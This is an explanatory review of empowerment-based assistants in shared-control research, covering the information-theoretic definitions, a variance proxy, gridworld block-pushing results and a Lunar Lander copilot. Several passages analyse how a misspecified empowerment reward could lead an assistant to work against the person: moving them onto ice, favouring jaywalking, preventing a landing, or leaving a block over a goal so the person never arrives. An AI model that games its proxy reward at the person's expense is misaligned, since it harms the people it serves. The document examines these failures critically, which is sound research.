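# How empowerment-based assistants behave in shared-control experiments

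## What an empowerment-based assistant is and how it is tested

An empowerment-based assistant is a learned program that helps a person by increasing how much the person's actions can change what happens next. It does not try to work out what the person wants. Researchers have tested these assistants mostly in small simulated worlds, where a program called a simulated human stands in for the person. A few studies have used human participants.

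*AvE* (Assistance via Empowerment), by Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), describes an example that later work has reused. A simulated person on a grid wants to reach a particular cell but is surrounded by blocks too heavy for them to move. A helper can move any block into a neighbouring free cell. It sees the person and the blocks, and must decide which block to move and where to put it without knowing which cell the person wants to reach.

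### Guessing the goal

Assistants usually rely on goal inference, which means estimating the person's goal from their actions and then acting to bring it about. The assistant starts with a list of candidate goals and a probability for each. After every action, it raises the probability of the goals that the action fits and lowers the rest. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) describes a system that uses this approach for remote control of robots, and *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) also applies it to teams of people and robots. Javdani and colleagues criticized most earlier systems for waiting until they could identify one goal with confidence, which may not happen until the user has nearly finished. Their own method still needs a list of candidate goals, but it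 starts helping earlier by choosing actions that lower the expected remaining cost across all the goals that are still possible.

The list of candidate goals may omit the true one, in which case new evidence only shifts probability among wrong answers. Or it may be so long (every cell on the grid, say) that a handful of steps cannot separate the candidates. In the block world, either failure can end in deadlock. The assistant, mistaken or unsure, puts a block on the cell the person wants, and the person walks up to it and waits. Waiting gives the assistant no new evidence, so nothing moves until the run times out. Goal inference also needs a model of how people pursue their goals, and someone who behaves less rationally than the model assumes will mislead the assistant.

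Du and colleagues did not give their assistant a list of possible goals. It moves blocks so that the person can reach more places, regardless of which one the person wants to reach. They also consider who should do the task. In a hallway full of heavy objects, a robot could clear a path or carry the person to the far end. They concede that either might be right depending on the context, but only clearing a path leaves the person as the main actor.

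### Empowerment in bits

*Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) gives an exact measure of how many places an agent can reach, though it was written with evolving organisms in mind rather than assistants. It treats the world as a communication channel whose input is a sequence of actions and whose output is a later state. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, the largest amount of information that the actions can carry about the state they lead to.

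The information here is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Information theory writes uncertainty as entropy, H, and counts it in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For actions A and resulting state S:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

The first term is the uncertainty about where the person will end up before anyone knows what the person did. The second is what remains once the actions are known. The result depends on how often the person picks each action, and capacity removes that dependence by taking the best case over every possible way of picking:

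empowerment of state s = the maximum, over all distributions of action sequences, of I(A₁…Aₙ; Sₙ | s)

The designer chooses the number of steps n, called the horizon, and the output of the channel. Klyubin and colleagues use the agent's sensor readings as the output, so influence that the agent cannot perceive does not count. Du and colleagues use the state itself.

A person in a corridor can step left or right. If both sides are free and the person chooses each action half the time, there is one bit of uncertainty about the resulting position before the action is known and none afterwards. The mutual information is 1 bit, and no other mix of the two actions gives more, so empowerment is 1 bit. If an immovable block stands on each side, the person stays in place whatever they try, so H(S) is zero and empowerment is 0 bits. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv,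 2005) makes the same point about an agent with a hundred actions, which has no control if they all have the same result. If the corridor is clear but slippery, and each step goes the wrong way one time in ten, knowing the action still leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty. Empowerment then falls to about 0.53 bits because the person's control is less reliable.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in their survey chapter *Empowerment* that when nothing is random, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states an agent can reach. On an open grid, an agent that can move in four directions or stay put can reach 61 cells in five steps, which is 5.93 bits. In the box experiments of Klyubin and colleagues, an immovable box nearby lowered this to as little as 5.86 bits. A box that the agent could push raised it to as much as 7.79 bits, because each final position of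 the box counted as a separate outcome.

Counting outcomes is stricter than counting options. Du and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that operates four doors, one too small for the person and two leading to the same place. Opening all four lets the person reach no more places than opening two usable doors that lead to different places. But counting outcomes also includes differences that nobody cares about, such as where a pushed box came to rest.

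The definition uses the maximum only to measure empowerment. It does not assume that the person acts in the way that achieves the maximum, which would mean choosing actions purely to spread out the results. Salge and colleagues therefore describe empowerment as potential influence, meaning what an agent could do rather than what it does. They also note that a program that maximises empowerment will not seek out a desired end state if that state offers few options.

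### Effective empowerment

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) measure actual rather than potential empowerment. Their effective empowerment is the information that a person's actions carry about future states, given how the person and the assistant actually behave. At each moment, they take the mutual information between the person's current action and the state at a randomly drawn later time. They then sum these terms over the whole interaction, giving later moments less weight. They use actual behavior because a learning program has samples of how the person currently behaves but not of how an ideal controller would.

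If both sides of the corridor are free and the person goes left nine times in ten, empowerment is still 1 bit, but effective empowerment over that single step is about 0.47 bits. If the person always goes left, effective empowerment is zero, even though the way right is open. (If the person's goal changes from run to run and the assistant cannot see it, the choices look varied from outside and effective empowerment stays above zero.) Effective empowerment can therefore rise because the person's actions have more effect or because the person acts less predictably, and a judge who sees only the total cannot tell which. For the same channel, effective empowerment can never exceed empowerment, because empowerment is the maximum over possible behaviours and the person's real behaviour is one of them. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human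 Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves this for people who react to what they see as they go.

Both quantities are hard to compute outside toy environments. Du and colleagues instead use a proxy, the variance of the end states in random simulated futures, and Myers and colleagues estimate theirs with contrastive learning.

### How the assistant learns, and where it acts

All of these assistants come out of reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, here the positions of the person and the blocks. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. A *reward* is a number that the program receives after each step, and training adjusts the policy so as to collect as much reward as possible over time. Du and colleagues use the reward

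R = R_original + c × (estimated empowerment of the person)

where R_original covers anything else the designer cares about, such as avoiding collisions, and the weight c sets how much empowerment matters beside it.

An *episode* is one run from a starting position to an ending, such as a reached goal, a crash or a time limit. A *training seed* is the number that starts the random-number generator, so a new seed gives the program different random numbers while it learns. Many episodes with one trained assistant show how reliable that assistant is, but judging the training method requires repeating the training with several seeds. Du and colleagues averaged their simulated lander results over 100 episodes and 10 seeds.

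The block world is a shared workspace, where the user and assistant act as separate bodies in one environment. In shared autonomy, they jointly control one machine. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) defines shared autonomy as control authority distributed between operator and system, and describes a common version in which the robot blends the user's command with its own. An assistant that shares controls in this way is called a copilot.

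Interference is any assistant behaviour that blocks, overrides or delays what a person is trying to do, and its form depends on the setting. A helper with its own body can leave a block on the person's destination, while a copilot can replace the person's command with a different one. The setting also changes what empowerment measures. Du and colleagues point out that when two parties steer the same craft, their empowerment is coupled. A high score may therefore mean that the craft is easy to steer, without showing whose commands are steering it.

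### What a test should include

A rise in empowerment is poor evidence that the assistant helped, because the assistant was trained to raise it. A test needs a separate measure of success, such as goals reached, steps taken or safe landings. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues constructed a case in which the two measures favour different policies. A person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. Under one assistant policy, a board of seven switches responds to the person, but every route to a goal is closed. Under the other, the routes work and the switches do nothing. The person can flip one switch or none at each step, so the switchboard policy allows eight choices per step and scores 9 bits of empowerment. The useful policy scores about 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximised empowerment would therefore choose the switchboard, and the person would reach no goal.

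That interface is contrived, but the same paper also compares the measures in 1,000 random environments that contain no useless switches, where every outcome is a possible goal. It ranks the states of each environment by empowerment and by a score that rises with the person's average chance of reaching a goal. The average rank correlation between the two was 0.58 (Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two orderings are identical). *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) measures goal achievement and empowerment separately. The user and a bystander, whom the assistant is not meant to help, each earn a point for every goal they reach, and another procedure estimates their empowerment.

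A run with no assistant shows whether the person would have done as well alone. When the person is walled in by blocks, unassisted success is zero by design, so any assistant that ever moves the right block will beat this baseline.

A random assistant, which picks its actions by chance, is a useful control because random shoving will also eventually free a trapped person. An assistant that does better than the random one has learned something useful, and one that does worse is getting in the way. Myers and colleagues include this control, but Du and colleagues report none for their gridworld.

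Human participants may rate a copilot well simply because they believe they are getting help. *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (2020) addresses this with a placebo copilot, and its participants knew the real and placebo copilots only as A and B.

When a person and a copilot share the controls, the opposite worry is that the copilot is doing the job by itself. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared people alone, the copilot alone and the two together in a landing task. The pairs succeeded more often than the copilot alone but also crashed more often, though with four participants the paper calls the evidence mainly anecdotal. If the copilot's reward combines empowerment with a reward for finishing the task, the test also needs a second copilot trained only on the task reward. Otherwise the empowerment term may get credit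 for what ordinary training achieved. Du and colleagues ran that comparison on their lander.

Comparing an empowerment-based assistant with one that infers the person's goal tests whether avoiding the guess is better than guessing. For a fair comparison, the goal-inference assistant should be tested with a short, correct list of goals as well as with the long or faulty lists that are expected to make it perform worse. Du and colleagues tried both kinds, and inference did better when the list was short and correct. The goal-inference assistant should also be current, because beating a decade-old one with a fixed list would show little about how empowerment compares with newer systems. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), for example, estimates goals with a particle filter, a method that keeps a changing population of weighted guesses, and 11 of its 12 participants preferred the resulting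 system to the alternatives, which included plain remote control.

The last control is an oracle, an assistant that knows the goal from the start. No real product could have that knowledge, but the oracle shows the best performance an assistant could be expected to reach. If the oracle fails too, the task was one where no assistant could help, and a low score isn't evidence against the empowerment method. If the oracle and every alternative succeed equally often, the task is too easy to compare them by success rate, and the number of steps is a more useful measure. *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy* (2021) does something similar for a simulated lander, plotting each copilot's reward against two lines, the pilot's reward without help and the best reward achieved in that environment.

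## Estimating empowerment from simulated rollouts

Du and colleagues added c × E(s_h) to their assistant's original reward, where E(s_h) is the estimated empowerment of a person in state s_h. The estimate has to be fast to compute because training needs a value for every state the program passes through, up to half a million for each copilot in the simulated lander experiments.

### Why the exact value is expensive

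The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm is the standard way to find a channel's capacity, and Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) set it out step by step in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*. Its input is the probability of each outcome under every possible sequence of actions. It begins by giving all sequences the same probability. It then scores each sequence by how much its outcomes differ from the average over all sequences, multiplies the sequence's probability by the exponential of that score, and rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. This shifts probability from sequences that duplicate each other to sequences with distinctive outcomes. The algorithm repeats the scoring and rescaling until the probabilities settle, and the average score is then the empowerment.

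The reweighting can change the estimate a lot. Jung and colleagues describe an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the agent picks every action equally often, its choice carries only about 0.08 bits of information about the result, because the result is nearly always the same. The algorithm gives the last action half the probability and gets 1 bit, the correct value for two outcomes.

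The algorithm needs a lot of computation because the number of sequences is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of steps. The lander has six actions, so five steps already give 7,776 sequences. When positions are continuous, the algorithm compares every sequence with every other, using a batch of sampled outcomes for each comparison. With the 200 samples that Jung and colleagues used, one round at one state would take about 12 billion operations. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes the algorithm as unsuitable for a robot that must compute empowerment while it runs. Du and colleagues say that even sampled approximations take too much computation for studies with human participants.

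Empowerment is also hard to compute in continuous worlds. *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020) notes that the capacity of a continuous channel is unknown except in a few special cases. And if nothing is random, even slightly different pushes produce different end positions, so every action counts as a separate choice and empowerment sits at its maximum almost everywhere. Jung and colleagues therefore added artificial noise to blur similar outcomes. Too little noise left every state looking maximally empowered, while too much made the effects of different actions indistinguishable. They found a workable amount by trial and error. The "true" empowerment of a simulated pendulum or lander therefore depends partly on how much noise the experimenter chose to add.

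### Counting end states

On a grid where nothing is random, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable states, so the algorithm isn't needed. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, used this shortcut in a three-dimensional block world inspired by Minecraft. Their agent had 12 actions and looked 15 steps ahead, so there were about 15 quadrillion possible action sequences. They drew 1,000 sequences at random, counted the distinct locations where the agent ended up, and took the logarithm.

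Du and colleagues used the idea in their gridworld. They simulated 1,000 trajectories and took the logarithm of the number of distinct final states of the person and the blocks.

When each action sequence always leads to the same state, random sampling can underestimate empowerment by missing reachable states, but it can't overestimate it. If a random sequence reaches a state with probability p, m samples find that state with probability 1 − (1 − p)^m. Salge and colleagues tried a case with ten reachable states, where a random sequence reaches one state with probability 91% and each of the other nine with probability 1%. The true empowerment is 3.32 bits. By their formula, 100 samples find between six and seven states on average, which gives about 2.7 bits, while 1,000 samples almost always find all ten.

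Random sampling biases the agent toward places it can reach by several routes. Some researchers consider this partly an advantage, because the agent can still reach those places if one route closes. The bias is less welcome in an assistant, because a trapped person may have only one long way out, and random sampling tends to miss such routes.

The estimate also depends on which parts of the state are counted. Salge and colleagues counted only the agent's location, whereas Du and colleagues included the positions of the blocks. The person cannot move the blocks, so if only the person's moves vary in the simulation, the blocks add nothing to the count. If the helper's moves vary as well, some of the counted states reflect the helper's choices rather than the person's. Du and colleagues do not specify in their description of the gridworld whether the helper's moves varied.

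Salge and colleagues warn in their earlier survey that, with a long enough horizon, an agent in a small maze can reach every square from every other, so the number of reachable squares is the same everywhere. That number would then give an assistant no signal until someone was completely walled in.

Counting distinct final states doesn't work when positions are continuous. A thousand random flights of a lander end at a thousand slightly different points, so the estimate would be log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, from almost any starting state. Du and colleagues therefore needed a different method for their lander.

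### The variance proxy

What they used instead was the variance of the end states. They call it an "empowerment-inspired" bonus, and their Algorithm 1 computes it as follows:

1. Set a simulator to the current state and start an empty list.
2. Pick a random action and advance the simulator by one step. Do this T times.
3. Add the state that the simulator has reached to the list.
4. Go back to the starting state and repeat until the list holds N end states.
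5. Flatten the list into one row of numbers and return their variance.

That variance replaces E(s_h) in the reward. For the lander, N was 10 and the end states were the lander's final positions. With a five-step horizon, this would take 50 simulator steps per state, compared with 12 billion operations for one round of Blahut-Arimoto. This reduction in computation depends on having a simulator that can start from any state the person gets into, which is easy in a video game and much harder in a kitchen.

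Ten samples give only a rough estimate of the variance. If the end positions are approximately normally distributed, the typical error is nearly half the true variance. This may not matter much in training, since errors average out over many visits to similar states.

Step 5 could cause more trouble because, taken literally, it flattens the horizontal and vertical coordinates into one row before taking the variance. If every simulated future ended at the same point, (0, 10), the row would be 0, 10, 0, 10 and so on, with a variance of 25, even though the futures do not differ. Taking the variance of each coordinate separately and adding the results would avoid this.

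Variance also depends on units. Measuring positions in centimetres instead of metres multiplies it by 10,000 but doesn't change the number of bits. A value of c that works with one estimator or scale is therefore a poor guide to what will work with another.

Variance is related to control because it stands in for H(S), the first term of the mutual information H(S) − H(S | A). The proxy drops the second term. Du and colleagues state that this assumes homogeneous noise, meaning that chance disturbs the outcome equally in every state, and a high signal-to-noise ratio, meaning that the person's actions move the outcome much more than chance does.

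One of the special cases with a known capacity, the linear Gaussian channel, shows the assumptions at work. There the end state is a fixed multiple of the action plus bell-shaped noise. In one dimension, with a limit on the average strength of the actions, the capacity is

½ log₂ (total variance of the end state ÷ variance due to noise)

If the noise variance is 1 everywhere, a state with total variance 4 has 1 bit of empowerment and a state with total variance 16 has 2 bits, so ranking by total variance gives the right order. If noise accounts for all 16 units of variance in the second state, its empowerment is zero, but the variance proxy still ranks it first.

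### Where the proxy misranks states

The errors are easiest to see with a person on a line, whose possible end positions are all equally likely in the random futures.

| Where the person ends up | Variance | Log of state count | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 10, by choice | 25 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7, by choice | 2 | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Anywhere from 0 to 10 in whole steps, by chance | 10 | 3.46 bits | 0 bits |

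In the first row the average position is 5 and both ends lie 5 away from it, so the variance is 25. In the second row the squared distances from the average are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, so the variance is 2. The person has two options in the first row and five in the second, but an assistant trained on variance would work to bring about the first situation, because the reward is more than twelve times as high. Neither row contains any noise, so both of the stated assumptions hold, yet the proxy still ranks the two situations in the wrong order. Variance is a reliable proxy only if outcomes also follow roughly the same pattern in every state, just spread more widely in some than in others.

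The third row is an icy patch where the person slides to a random position whichever way they step. The uncertainty about where they will stop is 3.46 bits whether or not the step is known, so the step carries no information and empowerment is zero. Yet the variance is five times that of the second row, and counting end states is even worse because it ranks the ice above everything else. An assistant using either estimate could be rewarded for moving someone from firm ground onto ice. An estimator that keeps the second term should avoid this error. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* does this for bystanders by estimating mutual information.

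The proxy also undervalues outcomes that few actions reach. For the agent with 100 actions, if the common outcome is at position 0 and the rare one at position 10, the variance under random actions is 0.99. It would be 25 if the actions split evenly between the two positions, although empowerment is 1 bit in both cases. With ten one-step rollouts, the proxy would miss the rare action about nine times in ten and return exactly zero. An assistant could therefore block the rare outcome and lose almost no reward.

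### The pendulum comparison

Du and colleagues used a pendulum as evidence that the proxy behaves sensibly. The pendulum is a common test case because its empowerment map is well known. In *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time*, Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby (2017) explain that a weakly powered pendulum can controllably reach fewer states from the bottom than from the upright position. Jung and colleagues had earlier built an agent that always took the action leading to the highest three-step empowerment. The agent swung the pendulum up and kept it balanced without being given that goal, and its path closely resembled an optimal controller's.

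Du and colleagues plotted the variance proxy and the known empowerment of a pendulum side by side. Both maps peak where the pendulum stands upright and are comparatively low wherever it has too little energy to go over the top.

This comparison is fairly weak support because it was made by eye, with no correlation and no count of the states that the proxy ranks in the wrong order. The pendulum is also a favourable case, since it is a smooth system with one moving part and has no features like two distant exits or a patch of ice. Du and colleagues describe the comparison as motivation for the proxy and leave a rigorous study of the proxy's properties to future work.

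### The reviewers' objections

Du and colleagues' paper appeared at NeurIPS 2020, a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. All four reviewers supported acceptance, but the meta-review lists the simplistic test domains and the two noise assumptions among the paper's "clear limitations".

One of the reviewers of Du and colleagues' paper asked what would happen if noise differed between states, giving the example of a robotic wheelchair that has to get its occupant across a street. At a pedestrian crossing, the occupant almost certainly reaches the other side. Jaywalking has many possible outcomes, most of them presumably bad. The proxy would therefore favour jaywalking, for the same reason that it favours the ice. The reviewer also pointed out that Salge and colleagues' counting method was meant only for worlds without randomness. Du and colleagues conceded the point about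 noise, and their final paper states that the proxy assumes homogeneous noise and is sensitive to noise that varies between states, but they did not change the proxy.

The same reviewer suspected that the proxy would reward a copilot for preventing a landing, because a craft about to touch down has few possible futures left. The authors agreed that weighting the bonus too heavily has this effect. Exact empowerment would probably have it too, so a better estimator would not fix the problem.

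Another reviewer asked how the method would cope with more actions, since both test domains had very few. Du and colleagues accepted that the computation grows with the number of actions, but answered that many useful applications have few, such as steering a mobility device or steadying a utensil. They suggested that larger problems could use only the actions relevant to the task. However, if N stays at 10, the proxy takes no longer to run with more actions, but its rollouts cover a smaller share of them. A robot arm with seven joints that can each turn forward, turn back or hold still has 2,187 actions at every step, and ten random futures will try very few of them. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* later named scaling to high-dimensional settings as the major limitation of earlier work.

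Three reviewers wanted to see the proxy tested against real empowerment. Du and colleagues pointed to the pendulum and reran their gridworld with the proxy, which lowered the success rate by at most one percentage point but made the person take more steps. The reviewer who had brought up the jaywalking case found this convincing and raised their score. Another reviewer welcomed the new experiment but lowered their score slightly because the paper still lacked a rigorous study of the approach. That reviewer had also noticed that in both domains, having more reachable states directly improves the chance of reaching the goal. The gridworld is also an easy test of the proxy because moving a block away from a trapped person usually increases both the number of places they can reach and the distance between those places, so variance and state count tend to rise together.

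The last objection was about what the experiments are evidence for. One reviewer thought it "strong" to call the work an application of empowerment, given how far the proxy is from the original definition. Another complained that the paper used the lander results, which come entirely from the proxy, to support claims about empowerment in general, and recorded that the reply had not dealt with their concerns. The final version's lander section still calls the variance proxy "empowerment", after a one-sentence warning. The objection seems right. The main gridworld results do bear on empowerment, because counting states is a fair estimate of it when nothing is random. In the lander experiments, the copilot earned a bonus for keeping random futures spread out, and the landing rate alone cannot show whether this gives the pilot more control.

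## Moving obstacles for a simulated person

Du and colleagues used their block world to compare empowerment with goal inference. A program plays the trapped person and walks greedily towards its goal cell, one cell at a time. A trial fails if the person hasn't reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

In the results table, the person starts either in a corner of the grid, behind two blocks, or at the centre, with a block on each of the four sides. Du and colleagues tried other starts too, but highlight these two because a trapped person needs help most, and because empowerment is highest at the centre of the grid and lowest in the corners. Each assistant had 100 trials per start, with the goal placed at random.

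Du and colleagues gave the goal-inference assistant a list of candidate goals that contained either every cell or only two. The two-goal list sometimes left out the true goal. The empowerment assistant used the state count and assumed only that the person could step into any free neighbouring cell. The comparison also included an oracle that was given the true goal. Du's doctoral dissertation, *Human-Centric Reward Design* (2023), also reports results for the variance proxy.

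| Assistant | Corner: success | Corner: mean steps | Centre: success | Centre: mean steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.3 |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal included | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
| Empowerment (state count) | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.8 |
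| Variance proxy | 99% | 8.79 | 100% | 6.71 |
| Oracle | 100% | 4.1 | 100% | 1.91 |

The paper reports the same long-list figures for a list that includes the true goal and for one that doesn't. The long list contains every cell, so it always includes the goal. The second set of figures therefore probably adds nothing, and the table above omits it.

### How goal inference gets stuck

Du and colleagues attribute the failures to deadlock. Suppose the person is at the centre, the goal is two cells north, and the assistant treats every cell as a possible goal. The person cannot move, so the assistant has no movement to infer the goal from. It pushes the north block one cell further north to make room, which happens to put the block on the goal.

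The person steps north, which raises the probability the assistant assigns to the cells on that side, and then waits beside the covered goal. Waiting doesn't change the assistant's probabilities, so the situation stays the same until step 1,000.

The geometry probably explains why this happened so much more often at the centre, though Du and colleagues don't discuss it. A block next to the person can only move to a cell two steps from where the person started. At the centre, the oracle took 1.91 steps on average, which suggests a typical goal was about two steps away, so a displaced block had a good chance of landing on it. From a corner, the average goal was about four steps away, beyond where the blocks first landed.

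It also suggests why the assistant did so well with the short, correct list. When the list correctly narrows the goal to two cells, the assistant can put blocks anywhere else without risk, even before it has inferred which of the two the person wants. If the list is short and wrong, the assistant keeps two irrelevant cells clear and treats the real goal as a safe place to leave a block. If the list includes every cell, the assistant has no safe place to put a block.

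But the assistant should be able to learn from the person's waiting. Suppose ten candidate cells are still equally likely and one of them is under the block. A person who wants the covered cell will wait every time, while a person who wants one of the others might pause for no reason on one step in twenty. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the person wants the covered cell rises from 10% to 69% after one wait and to 98% after two. An assistant that reasoned this way would move the block within a few steps.

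So the long-list result depends on how the baseline treats a person who stands still. A reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper asked exactly how the baseline updates its probabilities, and the published description still doesn't give the rule. The gridworld code has been released, so readers can check. As described, the long-list failures look more like a weakness of this baseline than of goal inference in general. The wrong-list failures are harder to dismiss, because waiting can't raise the probability of a cell that isn't on the list. At most, the assistant could detect that none of its candidates explains the waiting and stop relying on the list.

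The deadlock is permanent because of how the simulated person is programmed. A human who found a block on their destination would probably point at it, complain, walk around it, or leave and come back. The simulated person cannot signal, and once it is beside the covered goal it stays there, because it only takes steps that bring it closer. The 50% failure rate therefore measures how often goal inference fails when the user neither signals nor moves away and the assistant learns nothing from the user's silence. It is a poor estimate of how often goal inference would fail a real person.

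### Why the empowerment assistant moves the block

The empowerment assistant's reward doesn't prevent it from putting a block on the goal either, but the assistant responds differently once the person is standing next to the block.

Suppose the assistant counts the cells the person can reach within two steps. (The experiment also counted the positions of the blocks, which this example ignores.) On open ground there are 13 cells, or 3.70 bits. A block directly to the north removes two of them, the cell it occupies and the cell behind it, leaving 11 cells, or 3.46 bits. If the assistant pushes the block one cell in any direction away from the person, the person loses only one cell, and the score rises to 3.58 bits. That push uncovers the goal, but the assistant would have made the same push if the goal had been on the other side of the grid.

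The incentive is much stronger at the start of a trial. With blocks on all four sides, the person can reach only the cell they are on, so their empowerment is 0 bits. Pushing any one block outwards lets them reach four cells, which raises their empowerment to 2 bits.

On their project page, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues explain that their assistant avoids the deadlock because blocking the person would reduce the person's empowerment. This is true of a block next to the person, but in the two-step example, a block three cells away doesn't reduce empowerment, even if it is on the goal. The assistant may well cover a distant goal and uncover it only when the person arrives, which could partly explain why its users took longer to reach the goal.

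Du reports that an inaccurate measure of empowerment occasionally led the assistant to block the goal, as the goal-inference assistant did. Sampling error in the variance proxy could be one cause. When a person takes two random steps beside a block, pushing the block one cell away raises the variance of the person's final position from about 1.24 to 1.48, or roughly a fifth. If the proxy used only ten random futures, as it did in the lander experiments, sampling error would typically be about a third of the variance, so the assistant would often fail to detect the improvement. With enough samples, this source of error would mostly disappear.

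### What the numbers can and can't show

The step counts leave out failed trials, so some of them are misleading. At the centre, goal inference averaged 2.27 steps with the long list and 2.57 with the short, correct list, but it failed in half of its trials with the long list and in none with the short one. The 2.27 average covers only the trials in which no block ended up on the goal. Counting each failed trial as 1,000 steps would raise it to about 501, but that figure would mostly reflect where Du and colleagues set the time limit. A better comparison would use only the goals that both assistants reached, but they don't report one.

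The step counts can be compared for assistants that succeeded in every trial. From the corner, the person took about 20% more steps with the empowerment assistant than with goal inference and a short, correct list (5.24 against 4.35). From the centre, the person took nearly twice as many (4.8 against 2.57), and about two and a half times as many as with the oracle. Du and colleagues call this a "slight performance cost", which is fair for the corner but understates the difference from the centre. The proxy was slower still, averaging 68% more steps than the state count from the corner, with one failed trial left out, and 40% more from the centre.

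Small differences in success rate mean little with 100 trials. A method with a true failure rate of 1% would complete 100 trials without a failure more than a third of the time, and a perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. So the proxy's 99% in the corner is no evidence that it is less reliable than the state count. The differences between the long list and the short, wrong list (90% and 92% in the corner, 50% and 55% at the centre) could also be due to chance.

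The gap between 50% and 100% is far too large to be chance. Even the corner result, 92% against 100%, would occur less than 1% of the time if the two methods were equally reliable. So the empowerment assistant did avoid a failure that affected this goal-inference assistant.

The 100% success rate is less impressive given the 1,000-step limit, because the average journeys in the table all took fewer than nine steps. A random assistant might succeed as often within that limit, and an occasional random push would also break the goal-inference deadlock. The step counts are more informative, because random pushing would presumably take much longer. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* later included a comparison with a random assistant, including on versions of the task with five to ten blocks.

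### Where goal inference does better

Du and colleagues conclude from their results that goal inference is the best strategy when the list of goals is small and correct. They argue for empowerment only when the list is wrong or too long, or when helping with the wrong goal would be too risky.

Du and colleagues also suggest combining goal inference with empowerment. When goal inference gets stuck, the person is standing next to the block that is causing the problem, which is when an empowerment-based assistant would move it. An assistant could therefore infer goals by default and switch to raising empowerment when the person stops making progress. This seems like the most useful idea from the gridworld, since it might keep the shorter journeys and still avoid the deadlock. They didn't test it, and Du still listed it as future work three years later.

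A hybrid would need a way to determine when to stop maximising empowerment, because some goals can be reached only by giving it up. The paper's example is a goal inside a narrow tunnel in a long wall. A person standing at the tunnel's mouth can reach 11 cells within two steps, or 3.46 bits, but at the closed end they can reach only three, or 1.58 bits. Even if a block fills the mouth, a person waiting outside can reach nine cells, or 3.17 bits.

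Whether the assistant moves that block depends on how far ahead it plans. If it considers only the present, it will clear the tunnel, because 3.46 bits is more than 3.17. If it maximises total reward over the whole run, it will do better by leaving the block in place, which earns 3.17 bits at every step. Clearing the tunnel would earn only 1.58 bits per step once the person has settled at the far end, or nothing more if the run ends when the person arrives. With the block in place, the person never reaches the goal, but the assistant's score does not reflect this failure.

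A reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper complained that it doesn't make clear how reinforcement learning is used in the gridworld, so it is hard to tell which kind of planner produced the results. The two highlighted starts wouldn't have exposed a conflict between raising a person's empowerment and helping them reach their goal. Someone in a walled-in corner has almost no empowerment to lose, and nearly anywhere they might want to go gives them more. Someone boxed in at the centre also has to gain options before they can go anywhere. A fairer test would include people who start out free and want to go somewhere confined.

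Goals like this are common outside gridworlds. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has far fewer choices of holiday. An assistant that protected the family's options would work against what the family wants.

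## Sharing the controls of a simulated lander

Landing a spacecraft is another goal that reduces empowerment, because a craft on the ground has fewer places to go than one in the air. Du and colleagues nevertheless used a landing game, Lunar Lander, for their test with human participants. The player must land a small craft between two flags, which are placed at random in each episode. The craft has a main engine underneath and a thruster on each side. At each step, the main engine is on or off and the left thruster, the right thruster or neither fires, which gives six possible actions. An episode ends when the craft lands, crashes or flies off the screen, or after 1,000 steps, which is 20 seconds at the game's usual 50 frames per second.

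The copilot chooses from the same six actions. It receives the craft's position, velocity, tilt and rotation, and whether the legs are touching the ground, but not the flags' position. It also has a memory of the user's last 20 inputs, which cover 0.4 seconds at the usual frame rate. During training it earns a reward for landing between the flags, plus a bonus equal to the variance proxy times a coefficient c. Du and colleagues compared this empowerment copilot with an ordinary copilot that had the same memory and landing reward but no bonus.

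### When the copilot replaces the pilot's input

The rule for sharing control comes from Reddy, Dragan and Levine's *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The copilot learns a value, Q, for every action in every situation, which estimates the total future reward if the craft takes that action now. An action is acceptable if

Q(action) − Q(worst) ≥ (1 − α) × [Q(best) − Q(worst)]

The copilot takes the acceptable action most similar to the pilot's input, measured by how many parts (main engine and side thruster) match. The designer sets the tolerance α from 0 to 1. At 0 the copilot always takes the action to which it assigns the highest value, and at 1 it always carries out the pilot's input.

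Suppose we score each action by how many points it is above the worst one, and the best action scores 10. The pilot fires the left thruster with the main engine off, which scores 3. With α at 0.6, the copilot accepts only actions that score at least 4, so it rejects the pilot's input. If firing the left thruster and the main engine together scores 7, the copilot does that instead, because it keeps the pilot's choice of side thruster. With α at 0.8, the cutoff would be 2 and the copilot would accept the pilot's input.

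The rule protects useful input only if the values are accurate. A poorly trained copilot will reject good commands as readily as bad ones. The rule also does not measure how much control the pilot has, so the empowerment bonus affects that control only by changing the values and therefore which inputs are acceptable.

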